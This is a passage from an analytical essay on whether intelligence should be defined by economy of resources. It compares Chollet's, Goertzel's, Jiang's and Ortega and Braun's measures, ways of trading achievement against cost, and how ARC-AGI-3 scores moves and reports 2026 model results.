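The break-even point varies widely in practice. *EnerGNN* (2026) describes a neural network that helps to find the best combination of items under constraints. Preparing it for one benchmark took 18.1 hours, which it recovered after about 125 problems. On a benchmark of auctions it never broke even, because an existing solver was already faster. The figure of 125 also depends on counting elapsed time. About 80 jobs ran at once for most of the 18.1 hours, so the preparation used well over a thousand hours of machine time. If machine time is counted instead, the break-even point would probably come much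 later.

*Power Hungry Processing* (2023) makes a related comparison for BLOOMz, a family of language models. The energy used to answer queries equals the energy used in training after about 200 million queries for the smallest model and about 590 million for the largest. A popular service might reach that point in weeks or months, but a model that few people use never will.

A buyer can reasonably ask how many tasks there will be, but using that number to judge intelligence gives odd results. In the example, the verdict reverses between task 10,101 and task 10,102, although neither system changes. Leaving out the resources used for learning avoids the reversal, but then a book of memorised answers scores very well. Counting only those resources is no better, because a system that never learns anything uses none.

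### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet avoids this problem by comparing what a system learns with what it had to learn from. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can "buy" it by building in knowledge or supplying more training data.

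His example is a table that stores a dense sample of the situations in a video game, with a suitable action for each. When a new situation arises, the program looks up the most similar one. With unlimited data, the program could master any video game, but it would be useless for anything else. He also cites OpenAI Five, which beat leading players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, weaker players had found strategies that reliably defeated it.

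Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. The learner trains on a task and generates a "skill program", which then faces new situations without further help. Skill is a property of the program, and intelligence is a property of the learner. With his notation slightly simplified, the learner's score is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)].

- ω is the value that the person doing the measuring places on the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
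- C is a curriculum, meaning a particular course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the learner to level θ, so a learner that sometimes fails scores lower.
- P stands for priors, which are what the learner already has at the start that bears on the task.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that it receives in training.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far the solution goes beyond what training alone would suggest.

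P, E and GD all rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the K in Legg and Hutter's formula. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and let K(S | X) be the length of the shortest program that produces S when X is already available. Then:

- P = [K(S) − K(S | learner at the start)] / K(S)
- E = Σ [K(S | learner at step t) − K(S | learner at step t and its new data)] / K(S), summed over the steps of training
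- GD = K(S | learner at the start and simplest training solution) / K(S)

Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. The learner's initial state supplies 200 of them, so P is 0.2, and training supplies another 300, so E is 0.3. If the initial learner and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly together leave 600 bits of S missing, GD is 0.6. With the other factors set to 1, the score is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. An otherwise identical learner that needs twice the experience scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

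An example from Chollet shows why the simplest training solution may not be enough. A program learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and that 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if greater than zero" fits both, but it fails if −0.1 turns out to be "true". A program that stored both points and copied the answer of the nearer one gets −0.1 right, though storing the points seemed wasteful during training. When the simplest training solution also passes the test, generalization difficulty (GD) is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

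Chollet counts only some of a learner's experience, and leaves out irrelevant data. If a learner masters a task in the first ten of a hundred steps, the other ninety don't count, but if it needs all hundred, they all do. Irrelevant built-in knowledge also counts for almost nothing. P measures how much a learner knows at the start, so it doesn't include the age of a species or the salaries of a machine's designers.

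He also distinguishes built-in knowledge from built-in strategies for learning. Knowledge about objects, numbers, space and other agents should count against a system, because it gives a head start on particular tasks. Learning strategies should not, because in his view they are the intelligence one wants to measure. He concedes that the distinction is subjective, and that the brain's navigation system could fall into either category. His formula, however, counts both kinds in P, which includes any help that the initial learner gives towards the solution.

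Chollet considered computation, time, energy and risk but left them out of his formula, though he said they could be added as penalties. He believed that efficient use of information was the most useful target for AI research, and that it often goes together with saving energy and avoiding risk. As a result, a learner that tests a trillion candidate programs scores as well as one that finds the answer at once, if both have the same priors and experience. A score on ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark Chollet introduced in the same paper, also counts the same under this formula whether it costs $4,500 per task or $45.

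Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, likes Chollet's informal definition but finds the mathematics unconvincing. The choice of programming language matters here, as it does for Legg and Hutter's score. If the two complexities in GD are 1 and 100, GD is 0.01. In a language where both are a million higher, GD is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, so a nearly trivial task becomes almost as hard as possible. The second language is contrived, and one could agree on a plain one, but no program can even approximate these complexities to within a fixed error. Gurevich also counts using less computation as part of efficiency, which Chollet's formula does not.

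In practice, Chollet recommends comparing systems that have similar priors and can reach the same skill on the same tasks. The one that needs less experience counts as more intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this standard is hard to meet by adding training data, but warns that a benchmark built on one kind of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

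### Thomas's explicit choice of resources

In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) does not specify which resources to count. He allows "any measure of the efficiency" with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, which explains observations by their underlying mechanisms and can be used to infer what would happen if something were different. A pocket calculator does not qualify as intelligent because it contains knowledge but creates none. Thomas does not call evolution intelligent either, because the knowledge it creates is not explanatory.

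Each of his three measures divides a gain by the cost in a chosen resource basis, such as time, computation or samples:

- The explanatory creation rate credits new conjectures that change what one would expect from an intervention. Each earns points for the tests it survives, and severe tests earn more. A model that predicts well but introduces no new mechanism gets zero.
- Counterfactual reach expansion credits "what if" questions that the system could not answer before, once new interventions have confirmed the answers. A climate model might gain the ability to simulate a doubling of carbon dioxide after its makers add cloud feedback.
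- Structural edit yield credits changes to a model's mechanisms that pass attempts to falsify them and are still standing after a set period, such as a feedback loop that a biologist adds to a diagram of cell signalling.

The first measure can rank either of two laboratories as more intelligent, depending on which resource is counted. If one laboratory earns 1.5 points in 3 months from 500 samples and another earns 3 points in 12 months from 300 samples, the first laboratory scores higher per month (0.5 against 0.25), but the second scores higher per sample (0.01 against 0.003). Thomas's notation at least requires whoever reports the score to say which basis they used.

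### Conventions in a measure and in a definition

Chollet says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid, and Thomas calls his own "proposed conventions". For a measure, choosing by convention which resource to count does little harm if the choice is stated openly. For example, a team short of data can count samples, and a team short of money can count computation.

Leaving the resource unspecified is a more serious problem for a definition. Changing the resource can reverse a ranking, whereas changing from metres to feet doesn't affect which of two people is taller. Under Thomas's definition, two people who count different resources could rank the laboratories in opposite orders and both be right. They could be exact by specifying intelligence per month or intelligence per sample, but they would then have two concepts and no single answer to which laboratory is more intelligent.

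One could instead accept that some pairs of systems have no ranking. Coecke and colleagues regard the order among resources as more basic than any numerical measure of them, and point out that when the order leaves two items unranked, different measures may rank them in opposite ways. A definition could likewise call one system more intelligent than another only if it achieves at least as much, uses no more of any resource and uses less of at least one. This definition would need no exchange rates, and it would leave machines A and B unranked. But adding resources to the list can undo a ranking, so the definition still depends on which resources someone chose to include.

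Chollet argues that data and built-in knowledge can give a system skill without intelligence. This suggests a better basis for choosing which resources to count, namely whether they can substitute for the ability in question. Computation can, since a machine with enough of it can try every possibility, which is why Omohundro put a cap on resources. By this reasoning, a definition should count computation, even though Chollet's formula does not. The reasoning doesn't establish how much computation is equivalent to one more example.

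## How to combine achievement and cost in one score

Even with an agreed set of tasks, an agreed system boundary and a single unit of cost, a definition by economy must still say how much achievement makes up for how much cost. Suppose that three systems attempt the same 100 tasks:

| System | Tasks solved | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 900 |
| B | 50 | 100 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 |

There are four usual ways to compare systems on achievement and cost: divide achievement by cost, subtract a penalty for cost from achievement, compare what each system achieves on the same budget, or rank one system above another only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one.

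### Division

Dividing tasks solved by cost gives A 0.1 tasks per unit, B 0.5 and C 2. C ranks as the most intelligent, although it failed 99 tasks out of 100 and may have solved only the easiest one before stopping. Any system can raise its ratio by skipping tasks that cost more than its average. If one of A's 90 solutions cost only 0.4 units, A could score 2.5 and beat C by solving that task alone.

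Small changes in what is counted can also overturn the ranking. If every system needs 10 units to start up and the examiners include them in the cost, the ratios become 0.099 for A, 0.455 for B and 0.095 for C, so C falls from first place to last. C also falls to last if the examiners decide that the task it solved was too easy to count and take one task off every total, because its score is then zero.

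### Subtraction and the price of resources

The second method uses the formula

score = achievement − λ × cost,

where λ is the price of resources, the number that says how much achievement one unit of cost outweighs. At λ = 0.02, for example, a system has to solve one more task to justify using 50 more units.

| λ | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 | 1 | A |
| 0.02 | 72 | 48 | 0.99 | A |
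| 0.05 | 45 | 45 | 0.975 | A and B |
| 0.2 | −90 | 30 | 0.9 | B |
| 0.6 | −450 | −10 | 0.7 | C |

A solves 40 more tasks than B and uses 800 more units, so they tie when λ is 40/800, or 0.05. A ranks above B only when λ is lower than that. C overtakes B when λ is about 0.49, and when λ is above 2 even C would score higher switched off. Subtraction can therefore favour a nearly idle system too, but only at a value of λ that somebody has openly chosen. Counting the 10 start-up units doesn't change the order, because it lowers every score by the same amount.

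A's score reaches zero at a price of 0.1, B's at 0.5 and C's at 2, the same numbers that division gave. Division therefore ranks systems by the highest price at which they are still worth running. That price might be useful to a buyer who fears a rise in electricity prices, but it is an odd measure of intelligence.

When λ = 0, the cost term disappears and the score depends only on achievement. The achievement-only account and the account that includes cost therefore differ only in the value of λ. Someone who thinks economy should only break ties can choose a very small λ. If two systems solve the same tasks, the one that uses fewer resources will then count as more intelligent, but almost any difference in achievement will outweigh a difference in cost.

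### A fixed budget

On a budget of 100 units, B solves 50 tasks and C solves at least 1, but the totals don't show how many A would solve. If A works steadily at 10 units per task, it will have solved 10. If it does the easy tasks first, it might have solved 70 within the budget and used the other 800 units on the last 20. If it starts with a long period of learning, it might have solved none. A comparison on a fixed budget requires the whole curve of achievement against cost, or a new trial that stops at the limit.

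The same question applies to B and C at larger budgets. With 900 units, B might solve 95 tasks or still only 50. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) suggests treating the ability to exploit extra resources as a dimension of intelligence, and wonders whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work even slightly better.

This rule gives no credit for unused units, so C gains nothing by stopping early. But it also gives the same score to a system that solves 50 tasks with 3 units and one that solves 50 with all 100. A budget therefore works like Omohundro's cap on resources, and does not by itself make using less a sign of intelligence.

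A score can still reward economy indirectly, because saving a resource such as memory can leave room to achieve more. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 ARC Prize competition that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with one graphics processor and nine hours. To run a model with 176 billion parameters alongside several agents, the entry removed some of the model's components and stored others at three bits per number. One of the submissions also used weights produced beforehand by reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the nine hours did not include that training.

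### Ranking without a price

Pareto comparison cannot rank A, B and C, because in any pair of them the system that achieves more also costs more. It could rank B above a fourth system that solved 45 tasks for 120 units. It places one system above another exactly when subtraction would do so at every positive λ, so it doesn't require a choice of λ.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) applies this method to language models. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, so it ranks higher however much weight cost is given. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models on the Pareto front for cost, and the method does not rank those models against each other. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index measures only achievement, with cost on a separate axis.

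The drawback of Pareto comparison is that it leaves many systems unranked. For example, it does not rank A, which completes 90 tasks, above C, which completes 1. A definition of intelligence that cannot rank these two does not fit well with how people ordinarily use the word, even if it is fair to users with different budgets.

### Yudkowsky's proposal and his doubts

In October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed the formula that Muehlhauser adopted. *Seq Rerun: Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* records two versions of it. One divides optimization power (the rarity of the outcome in bits) by the resources needed, and the other divides it by the amount of optimization that had already gone into building the system.

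The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing optimization by resources makes little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky largely agrees. He calls the division "very naive" and admits it is mostly a way to say that resources matter. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thinks the second mind is probably much better designed.

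Some arithmetic supports him. A blind guesser needs about 2⁴⁰ guesses, or 1.1 trillion, to hit a target with a rarity of 40 bits. If each guess takes one operation, the first mind has hardly done better than chance. A blind guesser would need about 10²⁴ guesses to hit an 80-bit target, but the second mind hit one with two trillion operations. Each extra bit doubles the work of a blind search, so a plain ratio of bits to operations undervalues the harder achievement.

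Hanson preferred what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for each combination of inputs. It shows how much one more unit of time or memory would add. Yudkowsky replied that this marginal figure is also a ratio, of a little extra output to a little extra input. But it can differ from the average ratio, and the difference matters when deciding whether a system should continue. Suppose a system can stop after completing 50 tasks with 100 units, or carry on to 90 tasks with 900 units. Over the longer run it averages 0.1 tasks per unit, but the last 800 units yield only 0.05 each. If λ is 0.07, the system should stop at 50 tasks, even though the average for the longer run is above λ.

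Yudkowsky still wants to count resources, because otherwise natural selection might look as intelligent as human engineers. He argues that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has. He recognises that comparing the two on equal resources ranks them without giving either a numerical score. He concludes that he may have to accept a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds have no ranking.

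He also doubts that anyone can put a price on the inputs and outputs of thought. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and it isn't obvious how much an essay uses up when it draws on a thousand memories. He thinks using market prices would only leave the valuation to hedge funds, and couldn't help someone who asks how intelligent the whole economy is.

An observer also cannot infer the relative value of resources from the system's own behaviour. Omohundro has argued that an AI should divide its resources so that moving a unit from one task to another brings no gain, which would give each resource a value relative to the others within that AI. But an observer who sees a mind give up two units of processing for one unit of memory cannot tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind is wasting half its processing.

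### What the saved resources could do

The last comment on Yudkowsky's post defines a resource as something that can serve several goals, but that an agent can't use for the others once it has used it for one. Under this definition, λ is how much the next unit of the resource would achieve if the agent used it for another goal. Efficiency then matters only because the agent can use what it saves for other goals.

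A uses 800 more units than B. If there are plenty of similar tasks and B continues to solve 50 for every 100 units, B could use those 800 units to solve another 400, for a total of 450 with the same resources A uses to solve 90. If there are no other tasks, the saved units have no use, so λ is zero and A is better. A and B are the same in both cases, so a λ set this way describes their circumstances. It is a good basis for deciding which system to run, but if it were part of a definition of intelligence, A would become less intelligent whenever more tasks became available for B.

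The commenter goes further and argues that it never makes sense to care how efficiently an agent pursues its ultimate goal, meaning everything it wants taken together. If achievement covers all of that, anything the agent saves in one place already counts as achievement elsewhere, and a penalty for cost would count the saving twice. On this view, the right λ for an agent's whole life is zero. Most tests, however, cover a small part of what an agent could do, so the benefit of a saving made during the test doesn't show up in the score. A penalty for cost can stand in for the missing tasks, but it then corrects for a limited test and gives no reason to include economy in the concept of intelligence.

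### Goertzel's efficient pragmatic general intelligence

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel adds resources to Legg and Hutter's sum. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, first separates goals from environments and lets the weights be any that suit the purpose, which gives "pragmatic general intelligence". He then divides by the resources used:

Π_Eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(T) × [η(Q) / Q] × V(π, μ, g, T)

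- ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment.
- T is a stretch of time, and τ(T) is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over that length of time and 0 if it doesn't.
- V is the achievement one can expect from agent π in that case.
- Q is the quantity of resources used, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that quantity.

The sum runs over every environment, goal, stretch of time and quantity of resources. Each achievement is divided by its cost before the results are added, so the score differs from total achievement divided by total cost. Suppose each task in the example has a weight of 1 and each system spreads its cost evenly over the tasks it solved. A then uses 10 units per task, B uses 2 and C uses 0.5. A scores 90/10, or 9, B scores 50/2, or 25, and C scores 1/0.5, or 2. C is now last because it solved only one task.

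This protection is weak, however. If C's one success had used 0.01 units, C would score 100 and rank first again. The formula can also favour erratic resource use, since it averages 1/Q rather than Q. An agent that always uses 2 units has an average 1/Q of 0.5. An agent that uses 1 unit half the time and 100 units the other half averages 0.505. With equal achievement, the second agent scores slightly higher, although it uses 50.5 units on average.

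Goertzel combines memory, time and energy into the single number Q "for simplicity", and mentions Pareto comparison as an alternative. He measures breadth separately, by the entropy of an agent's contributions across situations, the same H that measures uncertainty about a coin. If each system's successes contribute equally, A's breadth is log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits, B's is about 5.6 bits and C's is zero. He considers intelligence too open-ended for any one of these figures to capture fully.

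### A gentler penalty

A metric from 2026 grows its penalty much more slowly. Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, scores a system by

I = C^α × P^β / [1 + ln(1 + T/T₀)]^γ,

where C measures how compactly the system represents its data and model, P measures how well it predicts, and T is the resource cost. T₀ is a reference cost, and the three positive exponents set how much each part matters. The logarithm follows from an assumption that costs combine by proportion, so that doubling 1 + T/T₀ adds the same burden whatever its starting value. Jiang notes that measurements could refute this, for instance if the real burden grew faster than the cost.

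We can score the three systems with tasks solved as the only benefit and the exponents set to 1. With T₀ = 1, A scores about 11.5, B 8.9 and C 0.7. With T₀ = 100, A scores 27.3, B 29.5 and C 1.0. C can never win by using few resources, because the denominator is at least 1 even for a system that uses none. But the order of A and B depends on T₀, much as it depends on λ under subtraction. Jiang says that changing T₀ can change rankings and counts a new T₀ as a new protocol.

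The choice of exponents also affects the ranking. Jiang gives an example of three systems with values for compression, prediction and cost: a has 4, 1 and 1, b has 1, 4 and 1, and c has 2, 2 and 4. With equal exponents, a and b tie at 2.36 and c gets 1.53. If the compression exponent α is 2, a rises to 9.45 and b stays at 2.36. If the prediction exponent β is 2 instead, the two scores are swapped. Jiang proves that no choice of positive exponents can reverse a Pareto ranking, so the formula decides only the cases that Pareto comparison leaves open. He recommends applying strict limits, such as a maximum delay, before scoring, and reporting energy, memory and delay separately unless someone has fixed an exchange rate between them in advance.

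Jiang denies that CPR-IE is "a definition of intelligence itself". It measures efficiency under stated conditions, and users can choose different exponents. A definition of intelligence would have to justify one choice of exponents for everyone.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

*ARC-AGI-3* claims to measure intelligence, which it defines as efficiency in exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning. The test consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the aim by acting. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

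The score counts only moves. For a level that a system completes in a moves, when the human baseline is h moves, the score is

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]².

If the human baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 100, h/a is 0.1 and the score is 1 percent. At 20 moves the score is 25 percent, and at 10 it is 100 percent. The designers square the ratio because a plain one would still give half marks to a system that needed twice as many moves as a person. The cap of 1.15 is there so that a lucky shortcut on one level cannot swamp the rest. (The formula squares after capping, which allows 132 percent for a level, though the paper's text gives the maximum as 115.)

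A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores. With five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, and a failed level scores zero. If a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth (which scores 0.25) and fails the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47 percent. A game's score also cannot exceed the total weight of the levels completed. The test score is the average over all games.

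This method still uses division, but with changes that prevent a system like C from scoring highest. A system that completes only the first level can't score more than 1/15, however few moves it makes. The changes also limit the reward for economy. Two systems that complete every level in no more moves than the baseline both score 100 percent, even if one takes half as many moves as the other.

Because evaluations can cost tens of thousands of dollars, ARC Prize also limits each system on its official leaderboard to five times the median number of moves humans take on a level. The 100-move run in the paper's example would be stopped at about 50 moves and score zero.

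The human baseline comes from ten members of the public per game. ARC Prize ranks those who completed a level by their number of moves and takes the upper-median performer, for example the third of four or five. People who got stuck don't affect the baseline, and a game could enter the test if at least two people had finished it. The baseline has a large effect on scores. If better players had lowered it from 10 moves to 8, a machine that took 10 would fall from 100 percent to 64. Yudkowsky had warned against measures of this kind, comparing them to judging aircraft against the average pigeon.

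### Computing between moves

*ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game as moves. Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count. The paper says that counting moves penalises brute force, but this is true only of brute force within the game.

A system cannot replace all its moves with private computation, because nobody tells it the rules and no amount of thought will reveal what an unfamiliar button does. Once it has worked out the rules, though, it can search for a solution in its own model of the game without lowering its score. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did this when it had a place to run code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. The score therefore measures how economically a system uses experience, much as Chollet's formula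 does, and leaves out the definition's other resources.

ARC Prize reports monetary cost separately, on the cost axis of its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Anyone who agrees with ARC Prize that economy is part of intelligence needs both axes to judge a system, and must choose one of the four rules to combine them.

### Scores and costs since March 2026

When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 percent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and determines what it remembers. The standard harness lets the model carry forward its own notes, and the provider's adapter also preserves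 the model's hidden reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

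Every run with the adapter scored higher and cost less than every run without it, so Pareto comparison is enough to favour the adapter, with no need to set a price per point. Among the adapter runs, only those at high and maximum effort are on the Pareto front. High effort scored 1.3 percentage points more than maximum effort and cost $1,485 more, so it is the better choice for someone willing to pay more than about $1,140 per extra point. Dividing score by cost favours maximum effort, at 5.7 points per $1,000 against 5.3 for high effort.

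In these runs, the maximum setting cost the least with either harness, although a system might be expected to save moves only by using more computation. Perhaps this is because a model that plans less makes more moves, and each move adds to the cost. The result gives some support for using moves as a stand-in for all resources, but it comes from a single model, and another could behave differently.

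The results also depend on what counts as part of the system. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Astra had the harness. The figure to use for Astra is 99.9 percent if the harness is part of the system and 62.7 percent if it is an outside aid.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the adapter by December. On the standard harness it scored 70.3 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent. The report also lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without one. Tufa Labs won the competition for systems on limited hardware with a score of 72.56.

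ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many moves as a person or fewer. Before the launch, it had expected move counts to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could complete the games. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and used 51.7 percent fewer moves per level on average. For such models, move counts add little information beyond which levels they completed.

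Astra scores as more intelligent than the typical successful tester if the resource is moves, but less intelligent if it is money and λ is high enough. Astra's run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the brain's energy for one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. Comparing that with Astra's cost is uneven, because an AI company's prices also cover chips, staff and profit, but even the testers' fee is only about 1/25 of Astra's cost per game.

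## What a resource definition assumes about information

Everyone who plays ARC-AGI-3 starts without instructions. If one player had read the rules beforehand, she would probably need fewer moves, but nobody would take that as a sign of intelligence. We can learn little about the intelligence of two systems by comparing the resources they use unless they start with similar information. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence includes this condition in his definition of intelligence in *Living Together* (2017).

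### Same goal, same information

Lawrence treats intelligence mainly as a property of actions in a given context. He considers two agents with the same goal and the same information about their environment, and counts one as more intelligent "if it achieves that goal by deploying less resource". His example of a resource is energy.

Suppose someone has kicked a ball over a fence and knows where it landed. The direct route uses the least energy, so it is the more intelligent one. But if the ball is in an angry neighbour's garden, it may be better to watch first or take a longer route with cover, because a confrontation could use more energy. Lawrence concludes that choosing the best action requires a model of the environment that predicts the result of each action.

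The definition compares agents' resource use only when they have the same goal and the same information. It therefore assumes that we can say what information each agent has, and it does not rank agents who know different things. It also needs other conditions, because if two people with the same information take the same path to the ball, the lighter one will probably use less energy without being more intelligent.

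### The traveller and the map

Suppose a traveller reaches a crossroads where eight paths begin, each a kilometre long. One leads to an inn and the others are dead ends. The average distance she walks depends on what she knows and what she does:

| Traveller | Average walk |
|---|---|
| Has a map | 1 km |
| Asks the way at a farm half a kilometre off, then returns | 2 km |
| Tries paths at random and remembers the dead ends | 8 km |
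| Tries paths at random and forgets which she has tried | 15 km |

The traveller with the map walks 7 kilometres less than the one who remembers dead ends. She would lose that saving if she gave the map away, which suggests that it comes from the information and not from her intelligence. Reading a map takes some skill, but if both travellers can read one, we cannot infer from the 7 kilometres which of them is more intelligent.

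The other three travellers start with the same information, so Lawrence's definition can rank them. It puts the one who asks at the farm first and the forgetful one last, which seems right. But after one dead end, the traveller with a good memory still knows something that the forgetful one doesn't. If the definition required agents to have the same information at every moment, it could no longer compare them. It has to hold constant what agents know at the start and what they could find out, while allowing them to differ in what they learn, remember and infer.

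On this reading, the more intelligent travellers walk less because they gain or keep more information, so the distance they save is evidence of how well they handle information. This raises the question of whether intelligence is the saving of distance or the handling of information, but it doesn't refute Lawrence's definition.

Chollet's formula counts relevant prior knowledge against a learner, so someone who starts with a map has to achieve more to get the same score as someone who starts without one, whereas Lawrence's definition does not cover comparisons between the two.

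### Using a resource takes information

Information also affects what an agent can use. Oil seeped out of the ground for thousands of years before anyone knew how to run an engine on it. In the example of the village idiot, he could use the abandoned bank account but Einstein couldn't, because only the village idiot had the password.

Physics provides a clear example. In 1929 Leo Szilard described an engine made of a box with a single gas molecule inside and a partition down the middle. Someone who knows which half the molecule is in can place a piston on the empty side and let the molecule push it, which turns a little heat from the surroundings into work. Someone who doesn't know will choose the wrong side half the time and gain nothing on average. The box contains the same energy for both people, but only the first can use it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of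 decision-making with information processing costs*, similarly point out that we can't extract all of an ordinary gas's energy as work because we don't know the paths of its particles.

The claim that using a resource takes information is more useful when restricted to systems that choose among several uses for a resource, which are the systems whose intelligence is in question. A leaf uses sunlight and a waterwheel uses a stream, though neither seems to know anything. We could say that evolution or a millwright put the information into their structure, but if any structure that suits its purpose counts as information, the claim is almost trivially true. If only learned or represented information counts, the claim is false of leaves and waterwheels.

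### Information has costs too

A defender of resource definitions can reply that information takes resources too. Somebody had to survey the land and print the map, and the traveller has to carry it and spend a minute reading it. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) points out that information is always stored in something physical, such as a book, a hard disk or a coloured sticker.

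The same is true of Szilard's engine. To use the energy, its operator has to record which half the molecule is in, and must clear that record before using the same memory for the next round. Clearing it takes at least as much energy as the engine produced, so the operator needs energy to keep using information.

Information and resources depend on each other, but in different ways. Storing and clearing information uses resources as a matter of physics, though one can describe without contradiction an agent that does both without using any. AIXI, with its unlimited computation, is close to such an agent. It is harder to describe an agent that chooses well among possible uses of its resources but has no information about them. This gives some support to writers such as Carlos Gershenson and Michael Hochberg, who define intelligence by what a system does with information, but it does not show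 that resource use is irrelevant to how intelligent a system is.

### Measuring cost in bits

If processing information uses resources, perhaps resource use can be measured in units of information. Pedro Ortega develops this idea in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (2010). He had been impressed by AIXI but found it very hard to scale down to something practical, whereas spiders build webs and bees navigate complex terrain with very limited resources.

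Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, explain the measure with a blind search. An agent draws possibilities at random until it finds a suitable one, and may draw the same unsuitable one twice. If a fraction p of the possibilities are suitable, it needs 1/p draws on average, and the resources the decision uses are proportional to the logarithm of that number. The forgetful traveller, who searches this way, needs eight tries on average, and log₂ 8 is 3 bits, the same amount of information the map would have given her.

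The logarithm follows from three requirements. The amount of information needed must depend only on the probability of success, it must be higher when success is less likely, and the amounts for successive steps must add up. For example, narrowing eight paths to four takes 1 bit, narrowing four to one takes 2 bits, and doing both takes 3 bits.

Yudkowsky's optimization power uses the same formula to measure achievement rather than resource use. A definition by economy can't use the formula for both, because dividing achievement by resource use would then give every agent a score of 1.

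### Ortega and Braun's rule

Ortega and Braun turn this measure of cost into a rule for making decisions. An agent starts with a default, which gives the probability p₀(x) that it would choose option x without any deliberation. Deliberating changes these probabilities to p(x). The agent should choose the new probabilities that maximise

Σ p(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × Σ p(x) × ln[p(x) / p₀(x)].

The first sum is the agent's expected utility, where U(x) is the value of option x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the default and is zero if they haven't moved. The factor 1/β is the price of moving, so it does the same job as λ when we subtract cost from achievement. The best probabilities are

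p(x) = p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1.

Suppose there are two options with utilities 1 and 0, and the default is to choose either with probability 0.5. When β is 1, the agent should choose the better option with probability e / (e + 1), or about 0.73. The natural logarithm in the rule gives the divergence in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Converted to bits, the results are:

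| β | Probability of the better option | Divergence in bits | Expected utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Extremely large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent with β = 1 shouldn't try to be certain of choosing the better option. Certainty takes a full bit of information, which reduces its utility by 0.69. That would leave it with 0.31, less than the 0.50 it gets without deliberating.

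The agent can choose with these probabilities without calculating them. It draws an option from its default and accepts it if it is the better one. If it is the worse one, the agent accepts it with probability e^(−β) and otherwise draws again. With β = 1 it accepts the worse option 37 percent of the times it draws it, and with β = 3 only 5 percent. The average number of draws rises from about 1.5 to 1.9. Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar procedure with a million options and found that more search brought diminishing returns.

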